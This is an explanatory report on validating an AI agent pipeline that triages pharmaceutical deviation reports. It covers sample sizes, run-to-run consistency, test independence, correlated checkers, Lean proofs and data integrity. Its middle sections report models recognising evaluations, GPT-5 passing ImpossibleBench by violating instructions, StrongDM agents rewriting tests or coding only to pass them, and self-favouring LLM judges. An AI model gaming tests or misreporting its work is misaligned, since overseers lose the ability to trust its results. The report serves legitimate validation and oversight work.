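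If the manufacturer retests a failed pipeline on another 299 reports, the pipeline gets another chance to pass by luck. A pipeline with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. If engineers change the pipeline after a failure, they need new reports for the next test, because they may have fixed only the cases they saw.

### When the formula is too optimistic

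The formula assumes that the test reports are a random sample of those the pipeline will process, that one outcome doesn't make another more likely, and that testers recognise every miss. If one leaking valve produced 40 nearly identical reports, they count as closer to one case than to 40.

Running the same report many times doesn't solve this problem. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempt 50 computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, five times each. The model fully completed 42 of them every time, two of them four times, and six never. Those 250 runs gave little more information about the success rate than one run of each task would have. Similarly, running 20 high-risk reports 15 times each would produce 300 results, but the manufacturer would still know about only 20 reports.

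Wrong test labels can also invalidate a claim about a small error rate. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys. If the experts who label the deviation reports overlook the same contamination route as the pipeline, they will record the pipeline's misses as correct answers.

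### Choosing the high-risk reports deliberately

The manufacturer can avoid reading 15,000 new reports to find 299 high-risk ones by building a stratified test set, which takes a chosen number of cases from each risk group. A year and a half of old files should contain about 300 high-risk reports, and a few hundred low-risk ones would be enough to estimate reasonably well how often the pipeline escalates harmless cases.

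But somebody has to know which old reports were high-risk. If the specialists miss 60 of the 200 high-risk reports a year, a test set drawn from reports labeled "high" would leave out the ones people find hard, and the pipeline might miss the same ones. To find the missing cases, experts would have to reread a random sample of reports labeled "low". Only about one in 164 of those is really high-risk, so they would have to read nearly 5,000 to find 30.

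Results from a stratified set also need reweighting. If the pipeline catches 297 of 300 high-risk reports and wrongly escalates 15 of 300 low-risk ones, 95% of its escalations in the test are high-risk. In a normal year, it would correctly escalate 198 reports and wrongly escalate 490, so only 29% of its escalations would be high-risk. A manufacturer that planned its staffing from the unweighted figure would have far too few people to read the escalated cases.

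Testing subgroups separately takes still more cases. A packaging site that sends 1,000 reports a year has about 20 high-risk ones, so it would take 15 years to collect 299. If the manufacturer tests five subgroups at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one of its five bounds is too low could be as high as 25%. To keep that chance below 5%, it can test each subgroup at 99% confidence, which takes 459 high-risk reports per subgroup, or 2,295 altogether.

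Few manufacturers will have that many. They could accept a looser limit for a small site or pool it with similar sites, but pooling assumes that the pipeline treats the sites alike, which was false at Bhandari's packaging site. It is safer to leave the small site out of the intended use and have people keep reviewing its reports.

### Five steps at 99%

If each of the deviation pipeline's five steps is right 99% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95%. Roughly 490 of the 10,000 reports a year would then contain at least one error. For 99% of reports to have all five steps right, each step must be right with probability 0.99<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 99.8%.

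Showing that one step is right 99.8% of the time takes 1,497 test cases without an error, but showing that the whole pipeline is right 99% of the time takes only 299. The manufacturer should therefore base its reliability claim on tests of the whole pipeline and use tests of single steps to find where errors come from.

The multiplication gives the share of cases with an error at any step. The share of wrong decisions can be lower, because errors occasionally cancel and, more often, a later step catches them. For example, the pipeline might misread the time of an alarm as an hour later, which would point to the next batch, and then mistakenly fetch the record of the batch before that one, which is the correct record. If an ordinary program compares the time of the event with the batch record and stops four out of five retrieval errors, the retrieval step's effective success rate rises from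 99% to the required 99.8%.

Errors may also cluster. If all five steps fail on the same 1% of reports, perhaps because those reports are badly written, the pipeline is right 99% of the time instead of 95%. But out of 10,000 reports a year, that 1% is 100 reports. If all 100 were high-risk, the pipeline could miss half the year's high-risk reports even though each step was right 99% of the time. Each step's success rate therefore needs the same breakdown by risk and site as the final labels.

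### Failures too rare to test for

A miss rate of 1% means two missed reports a year, which the manufacturer may find unacceptable. If it wants no more than one miss in ten years, the rate has to be below one in 2,000. Showing that would take 5,990 high-risk reports without a miss, which is as many as the manufacturer receives in 30 years.

Software engineers faced this problem long ago in systems such as aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Extrapolating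 from data on one experimental program, they calculated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. The deviation pipeline is somewhat similar, since a computer could replay years of reports in a short time. But testers also have to decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out. At an hour of expert time per report, the 5,990 cases would take three or four people a year, if the manufacturer had that many reports.

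Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what developers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

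One reply is that testers usually have some evidence before they start. If a manufacturer had none and treated every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 299 test cases without a miss, it should estimate a 60% chance (300 in 500) of getting through the next year's 200 high-risk reports without one. Evidence from an earlier version of the pipeline or a similar factory could justify more confidence.

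But prior evidence is easy to overrate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to turn an expert's judgement into a cautious claim. If an expert is 99% sure that the pipeline misses fewer than one high-risk report in 1,000, there is still a 1% chance that it does worse, and in the worst case it would miss every one. The chance of missing the next high-risk report could then be 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the expert's 1% doubt. Tests are good at reducing this kind of doubt, because even a short test run with no misses rules out a pipeline that always fails.

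Another reply is to stop relying on statistics for every claim. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the National Research Council asks developers to make explicit claims, since no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Some claims about the pipeline need no large sample. If it has no access rights to the batch-release system, engineers can show from the design that it cannot release a batch, however the language model behaves. They can also prove that an ordinary program keeps a case open whenever the batch record is missing. The claim that the model recognises a high-risk report still needs testing, because no comparable proof exists for it.

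The manufacturer can also reduce the harm each failure does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, so the failure rate alone is a poor guide to risk. Suppose the manufacturer lets the pipeline close cases only for products that undergo a later test, and this test would catch nine in ten of the contaminated batches behind the missed reports. The pipeline could then miss up to 10% of high-risk reports while only 1% of all high-risk reports led to harm, and 29 test cases without a miss are enough to support the 10% limit. The weak point is the nine-in-ten figure, which needs its own evidence and has to hold for the batches whose reports the pipeline misses.

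For the deviation pipeline, limiting harm seems the most useful of these replies. It brings the required miss rate into a range the manufacturer can test, and a staged pilot can then add more cases.

### How consistent agents are

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks in every run or different ones. An agent that averages 90% over five runs might complete the same 90% of tasks each time. But if it has a 90% chance of completing each task in each run, it will complete only about 59% of tasks in all five (0.9<sup>5</sup>). Researchers therefore report how many tasks an agent completes in at least one of several runs and how many it completes in all of them.

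Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One has 165 general research tasks. The other simulates airline customer service and had 26 tasks left after the researchers removed the faulty ones. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. For each task, the consistency score is:

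**consistency = (2 × share of successful runs − 1)<sup>2</sup>**

Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent does the same thing every time. The researchers average the scores over all tasks.

Researchers found that reliability had improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy had risen steadily. Their combined measure of reliability includes consistency, robustness and how well agents judge their own success. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent (16.7%) scores 0.80 for consistency, and the most accurate (80.0%) scores 0.85. The lowest consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy.

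An agent can become far more useful without its consistency score changing. If it used to complete the same fifth of its tasks on every run and now completes the same four-fifths, its score is 1 in both cases. A flat score means that an agent's runs agree no more than they used to, but the number of tasks it completes every time may still have grown.

Three papers published later in 2026 tested newer models and counted successes directly. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) used 25 solvable engineering problems, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) used multi-stage analyses, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used business workflows. The table lists some of their results beside those of *cua-speedrun*.

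| Source | Model | Runs per task | Tasks right at least once | Tasks right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* | GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 96% | 64% |
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 88% | 84% |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 42% | 35% |
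| *DMAIC-Bench* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 48% | 29% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-5.4 | 20 | 91% | 31% |

The gap widens with the number of runs, so the last row isn't comparable with the others. The best recent models can still be very consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave 19 models 467 tasks involving long chains of calls to other software, and ran each task five times. The leading models' rate of succeeding all five times was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate. For a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was 26.3 points. But Princeton found small models at least as consistent as large ones in many cases, perhaps partly because its score also counts repeated failure as consistency.

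On harder tasks, there is still a large gap between succeeding in one run and succeeding in every run. On the business tasks in *BizAgentBench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol reached the goal without breaking the rules in 61.3% of runs, but succeeded three times in a row on only 40.0% of tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar software projects, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once and nine in all five runs. GPT-6 Astra fully solved only 36 tasks at least once, but solved 15 in all five runs. A programmer who can check several attempts might prefer Claude. The deviation pipeline gets one attempt at each report before it closes the case, so its owner would have more reason to choose GPT-6 Astra.

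Consistency improved more slowly than accuracy in the models Princeton researchers tested. Some newer models have nearly closed the gap on certain tasks, but a manufacturer can't assume its own task is one of them.

Runs that agree on the final answer can also differ in the steps they took to reach it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes runs that used the same tools in the same order but passed them different values. In the deviation pipeline, for example, two runs might open the records of different batches before classifying the report. A log that listed only tool names would look identical for both.

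Variation between runs also makes it hard to compare versions. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested each agent with two models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. Results for a single combination typically varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from one another. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, so a manufacturer that tries two versions of its pipeline once each may well choose the worse one.

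Running the same test reports several times requires no new expert labels and makes it easier to find reports that the pipeline labels inconsistently. If the pipeline has a 10% chance of missing a particular report on each run, one run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem and five runs have a 41% chance.

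## Independent tests and independent checkers

A test with enough high-risk reports can still mislead the manufacturer. If the model was trained on those reports, it may label them correctly and then do worse on new ones. The test must therefore be independent of the system, meaning that nothing in it has influenced how anyone built or tuned the pipeline. If a second model checks each label, it may repeat the first model's mistakes, so the manufacturer also needs a checker that is independent enough of the first model to be unlikely to go wrong on the same cases.

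### Keeping test reports away from the model

*EUC Annex 22 on AI & CIMCON Software*, a software vendor's slide deck, sets out draft Annex 22's detailed rules on test data. The manufacturer may collect the test data after training or set it aside from a larger pool before training. If it splits a pool, the staff who develop and train the model must never have had access to the test portion. The manufacturer must control access to the test data and keep an audit trail, a secure log of who opened or changed it. No copies may exist anywhere else.

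The manufacturer must also record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times, according to the trade publication Pharma Now. The number of times matters because engineers can tune a pipeline to a test without training on it. Suppose they write 20 versions of the pipeline's instructions, all of which truly miss 5% of high-risk reports, and test each version on the same 300 high-risk reports. On average, a version will miss 15. If the versions err on different reports, the best of the 20 will probably miss only about eight, an apparent miss rate below 3%. The engineers will choose that version, even though it scored better only by chance.

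The draft allows one exception to the separation of staff. QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22* explains that where separation is impossible, someone who has seen the test data may work on the model if paired with a colleague who has not. A small site may well need this exception, because the specialist best at labelling the test reports is also the obvious person to advise on the pipeline's instructions. With a language model, those instructions do much of what training does for a simpler model, so the people who write them should count as developers.

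All these rules depend on the manufacturer knowing what the model was trained on. Vendors train general-purpose language models on enormous amounts of text and usually don't disclose exactly what that text includes. The manufacturer can lock up its test reports and log every access, but it can't show that the vendor never had them.

How much this matters depends on where the reports come from. A language model's training data probably includes published inspection findings and textbook cases but not a factory's confidential deviation reports, unless an employee pasted some into a chatbot or the vendor trains on its customers' data. Testing can also leak the reports. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the manufacturer has to send the reports there, and the vendor might store copies outside the repository. The manufacturer would need a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping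 the reports or training on them.

The safest test reports are those that staff wrote after the vendor finished training the model. But collecting 299 high-risk ones takes about 18 months, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. A reasonable compromise is to test mostly on older confidential reports and compare the results with those from the newest ones. If the pipeline missed 3 of 300 older high-risk reports and 8 of 100 recent ones, the manufacturer should not rely on the result from the older reports, because the model might have seen them in training or newer reports might differ from older ones.

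### When a system can tell that it is being tested

Even a test on new reports predicts performance only if the system treats them as it would treat real cases. This is a safe assumption for a vial-inspection machine, because vials from the test kit look the same on camera as any others. It is not a safe assumption for all software. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it.

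A language model may detect the difference between a test and real use without anyone programming it to. Needham and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the people in the study. Both models and people found tests easier to recognise in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of chats, which is a problem for anyone testing a pipeline of agents.

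The researchers asked the models directly, so the study shows that models can recognise many tests but not that they act differently when they do. Other evidence shows that models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, and in one version GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The rate should be much lower on ordinary tasks, which a model can pass honestly, but the problem also arises in commercial work. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) reports that coding agents at the security-software company StrongDM took shortcuts that satisfied narrowly written tests but would probably not have worked in real use.

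A larger test doesn't solve this problem. If the deviation pipeline performs better on test reports than on real ones, 3,000 test reports will only measure the wrong thing more precisely. The manufacturer can make the test harder to recognise by using real reports in their original format and mixing them into the day's queue, since a separate file of 300 reports with invented batch numbers would be easy to spot. It could also ask another model to sort a mixture of test and live reports. If that model is right 80% of the time, the test reports contain clues that the pipeline might use too. If it does no better than guessing, the manufacturer has some reason to trust the test result, though the model may have missed some clues.

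### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

A pipeline can also pass a test legitimately and still fall short, because the test covers only part of what its users need. Programmers, for example, often use automated tests to decide whether a code change works. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses an automated grader to decide whether an AI model's code solves each of 500 real problems from open-source projects. In results published in March 2026, four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the grader. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

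The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated grader, even after the researchers adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68% of them. The researchers therefore treated 68% approval as a perfect score, so a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time scored 50%. On this scale, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader.

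Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem. The models had one attempt each, without the feedback a human programmer would get, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Current models may do considerably better. Still, the grader could not detect the faults that led maintainers to reject the changes.

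Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests from open-source projects may reject correct solutions, because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change and not every valid way of solving the problem.

The deviation pipeline's fourth step, which drafts the corrective action, has the same weakness. A program can easily check that a draft names a cause, a responsible person and a deadline. A specialist might still reject that draft because it proposes retuning the ventilation, which won't help if the door seal is leaking. The manufacturer therefore needs specialists to judge a sample of the drafts before it can know how reliable the automated test is.

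### Fixed rules as a replacement for the reviewer

Once the specialist no longer reads every report, the manufacturer can have software check the pipeline's decisions. The simplest checker is a program with fixed rules, such as a guardrail that compares the time of the event with the batch record.

Such a program doesn't interpret language, so it won't share a language model's misreadings as long as it gets its facts from somewhere else. It can catch the wrong batch record if it takes the time of the event from the alarm system, but if it takes the time from the model's summary of the report and the model has misread it, the program may approve the wrong record. The manufacturer therefore has to trace where each of the program's inputs comes from.

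The program will also miss any problem its developers did not think of, and nobody can write a rule for every way a batch might become contaminated.

### A second model as the checker

A second language model can read the whole report and object for reasons nobody listed in advance. Software companies have started using models this way. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, now lets its AI assistant Copilot approve proposed changes as well as review them, as Smith reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review code. According to Smith's *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026), developers can now produce code much faster than their colleagues can review it.

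What a second model adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. If each misses a share *p* of high-risk reports, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

**share that both miss = *p*<sup>2</sup> + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)**

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Suppose each model misses 10% of the deviation pipeline's 200 high-risk reports a year.

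| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | High-risk reports missed by both in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 6 or 7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 20 |

If the two models' errors are independent, the second model catches 18 of the first one's 20 misses, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it catches only nine. In that case, a manufacturer that multiplied the two miss rates would expect to miss two reports a year but would actually miss 11.

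A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. If a set of fixed rules missed 30% of high-risk reports, and its misses were independent of the model's, both would miss 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of those reports, or six a year. That is about half as many as the two models would both miss at a correlation of 0.5, although the rules alone miss three times as many reports as the second model does.

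The manufacturer can measure the overlap directly by running both checkers on 300 high-risk reports with known labels. If their errors are independent, both checkers should miss about three of the same reports. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both should miss 16 or 17 of the same reports.

Research on language models gives little reason to expect their errors to be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing wrong answers at random would have matched a third of the time if each question had four options. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying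 the second model from another vendor may help, but it does not guarantee independence.

The 60% figure can't go into the formula above because it describes only questions that both models got wrong, and doesn't measure how often both were wrong across all questions. The manufacturer still has to measure the overlap on its own reports.

A model that reviews written work may also be biased towards its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues found that language models scored their own summaries of news articles higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger. The models in the study are now old, and current ones may be more or less biased. The bias would matter most in the fourth step of the deviation pipeline.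 If the same model drafts a corrective action and then grades it, a high grade is weak evidence that the draft is good.

Even two very different models will make the same mistake if both receive the wrong batch record, so the second model should retrieve the record itself, preferably through a separate search. It should also classify the report before it receives the first model's label. The physicians in the dermatology study often abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong one, and the manufacturer has no reason to assume that a model would do so less often.

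Independence can also be lost if the pipeline can try again after a rejection. Suppose the second model wrongly approves one bad corrective action in ten. If the pipeline can rewrite and resubmit a rejected draft up to four times, and each verdict is independent, a bad draft has a 41% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Engineers can cause the same problem more slowly by adjusting the pipeline until the checker stops rejecting its drafts, because this removes only the errors the checker detects. It is safer to send the case to a person after the first rejection.

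### StrongDM's software without code review

StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can access a company's systems, has gone further than most in replacing reviewers. Its AI team started in July 2025 with three people, including the company's chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy. Under the team's rules, people may not write or review code. They write specifications and test scenarios, and agents write the code and revise it until it does well enough in those scenarios.

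The team concluded that ordinary tests were not enough after the agents took shortcuts. If a test is stored alongside the code, an agent can rewrite the test to match the code or write code that does nothing except pass the test. The team therefore writes scenarios that describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and often stores them outside the code. Willison, a programmer who saw a demonstration, compares this to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is effective but expensive.

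The team also built working copies of six outside services that its products depend on, such as the login service Okta and the messaging service Slack. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. A language model then judges the results. The team's main measure, "satisfaction", is the share of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

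Hidden scenarios make the test more independent of the agents that write the code, but they don't make the judge independent. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, so the judge may have the same blind spots as the agents. It adds that no human built the copies of the outside services. If the agents misunderstood how Okta treats an expired password, they could build that misunderstanding into both the copy and the product, and every scenario would pass.

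Running more scenarios can't correct a biased judge. Suppose the software fails in 5% of runs, and the judge approves every successful run but also 30% of the failed ones. The satisfaction figure will be 96.5% instead of 95%, however many scenarios the team runs. People could estimate the judge's error rate by reading a random sample of the runs it approved, which would take far less time than reviewing all the code.

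McCarthy's account contains no figures on defects, outages or security flaws in the finished software, and no comparison with human-reviewed code. It shows a company can build software this way, but it isn't evidence that the software is as safe as before. A customer deciding whether to trust the software would need to know how often products with a high satisfaction score later failed.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

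Mathematics has the best example of a checker that can replace a human reader. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and a few basic assumptions, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof and however confusing it is to read.

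In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. It was 17 million lines long. Someone who read one line per second without stopping would need more than six months to finish it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

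- Experts had already checked the Lean version of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in the library.
- Several checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

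One of those checkers went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used an AI agent, Claude Code, to run the checks. Nobody has to rely on the agent's opinion of the proof, because it only ran programs that other people can run themselves.

People still have to check what the proof proves. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A simple Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

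That mistake would soon be noticed, since nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally restricted the theorem to cases where *n* is a multiple of 4, Lean would accept a proof of it, even though the proof would cover only cases that Fermat had settled in the 17th century.

Checking a statement can also be a lot of work. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. To be sure the statement is right, somebody would have to check about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. According to the post, the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem.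 The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because other people had written and checked its statement before the proof existed.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

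None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. If someone had tried to write the faulty argument in Lean, the kernel would have rejected it at the step with the wrong sign. The three withdrawals, out of roughly 400 manuscripts without code, reflect only the errors that OpenAI had found after a day, and all three came from one mistake, so they do not show that 99% of those manuscripts are correct.

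A reader who checks only that Lean code compiles may also trust a result that Lean has not checked. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

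### Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that could let a malicious program get a false theorem past the kernel. A widely used second checker did not have this bug, but Lean (2026) acknowledges that someone had shown how a single false proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in the second checker. Because the bugs were different, an accidental error would probably not have passed both checkers, but someone deliberately looking for a proof that did could still find one. Multiplying the checkers' miss rates therefore makes sense for accidental errors, but not for a maker that is trying to get past the checkers.

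Some people worried that AI agents would look for such bugs instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. He still wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. Mathematicians used it on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the deviation pipeline could prove

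Programmers can use Lean for ordinary software too. In a March 2026 talk (*Lean*), de Moura described how a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean. The converted program passed its tests, and the AI then proved that it was correct for every possible input. Testing could not show this, because there are far too many inputs to try.

The deviation pipeline's manufacturer could do the same for its fixed rules. It could prove, for example, that no case closes while the event's time falls outside the times in the batch record. A person would still have to decide whether that is the right rule, but nobody would have to read the program.

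Proving that a program applies the label "high-risk" correctly is much harder, because no one has defined the label precisely enough. The manufacturer could write a definition, such as "isolator pressure below 10 millibar while product is on the line", and prove that a program applies it correctly. But this definition omits torn gloves and mislabelled cartons, so a program proven correct would still close both cases. Specialists would have to find such gaps by comparing the definition with real deviations.

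## Data integrity when an agent writes the record

A program proven correct still depends on the records it reads. The rule from the Lean example keeps a case open if the event falls outside the times in the batch record. If someone typed the wrong finishing time into that record, the program could apply the rule correctly and still close a case that should have stayed open. Drug makers guard against this by requiring data integrity, which means that records are complete, accurate, attributable and protected from undetected change. The deviation pipeline reads such records and writes new ones, including the file an inspector may ask for later.

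### Why regulators don't take records on trust

Data-integrity rules are strict because people in drug factories have falsified records. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) describes a practice called "testing into compliance", in which a laboratory keeps testing samples until one passes. Some laboratories hid this by passing off tests of real samples as trial runs of the instrument. By 2018 the agency was finding more and more data-integrity violations and had responded with warning letters, import alerts and court-enforced agreements.

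In one of the best-known cases, the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to felony charges in May 2013 (US Department of Justice, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to Pay $500 Million*, 2013). Some of the charges concerned stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its strength on the shelf. A laboratory stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals of several months. In annual reports to the FDA in 2006 and 2007, the company gave false dates for tests on several antibiotics from its factory in Dewas. It had done the tests weeks or months after those dates. It had also done some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. Many samples had waited in a refrigerator for unknown periods. The company paid $150 million in criminal fines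 and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims.

The laboratory's software could have worked perfectly throughout, because an instrument can measure a sample correctly while an analyst enters a false date or leaves the refrigerator out of the record. Software validation tests whether a program handles its inputs properly, but doesn't usually examine whether the person entering them wants a particular answer. The British medicines regulator's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (MHRA, 2018) warns that companies may rely too much on a system's validated state when people can still influence what it records. PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021) tells inspectors to look for motives, such as production targets that the process can't meet.

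For the same reason, PIC/S prefers fully automated processes that leave people little chance to intervene. But it also considers records more at risk when a process is complex and inconsistent, with open-ended or subjective outcomes. The deviation pipeline fits both descriptions. No analyst can change its results to meet a deadline, but the agent chooses which records to open and describes its own work in free text.

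An agent's errors may not be random, even though it has no job to lose. Developers train agents to produce work that people or automated graders will rate as successful, and StrongDM's coding agents found ways to pass tests without doing the work properly. The manufacturer has to find out whether the agent's false statements mostly make its work look better than it was, but it doesn't have to decide whether this amounts to a motive. Random errors would sometimes escalate a harmless case, and the person who received it would notice. If the errors always took the form "checked, nothing found", they would close cases, and nobody would notice the errors.

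### ALCOA+ applied to one closed case

Regulators summarize their expectations for records with the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. MHRA says the longer version adds emphasis but no new requirements.

Suppose the pressure in an isolator falls at 14:05. Batch 207 had left the filling line at 13:05 and batch 208 had started at 13:40, so vials were open at the time. The pipeline retrieves the record of batch 207, concludes that no product was exposed, and closes the case as low-risk at 15:20. The table defines each element as PIC/S does and applies it to this case.

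| Element | Requirement | In the isolator case |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the person or computerised system that did the task, and when | The log names the agent, its model version and the account it used |
| Legible | People can read the record and understand it | A quality specialist can follow the log without a programmer |
| Contemporaneous | Recording happens as the event takes place | The system saves each retrieval immediately, not at 15:20 |
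| Original | The first capture of the information survives | The file holds what the database returned as well as the agent's summary |
| Accurate | The record represents the facts truthfully | "No product on the line" is false, though it agrees with batch 207's record |
| Complete | Nothing critical to recreating the event is missing | The log includes failed searches and abandoned runs |
| Consistent | Records follow the same sequence, formats and units | The alarm system and the batch database have synchronised clocks |
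| Enduring | The record lasts for the whole retention period | The file is still readable after the vendor retires the model |
| Available | Reviewers and inspectors can get the record when they need it | An inspector can search it six months later |

The case could satisfy eight of the nine elements and still fail on accuracy, because even a perfect log would preserve the incorrect batch record. MHRA similarly notes that data integrity controls do not necessarily guarantee the quality of the data.

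Attribution is harder with an agent than with a person. The FDA objects to shared logins because they don't show which individual acted. If the agent used the specialist's login, the file would show that the specialist had closed a case they never saw. If all five steps shared one account, an investigator couldn't tell which step had opened batch 207. Each step therefore needs its own account. The log must also identify the exact model version and instructions, because a vendor can change the model without changing the product name.

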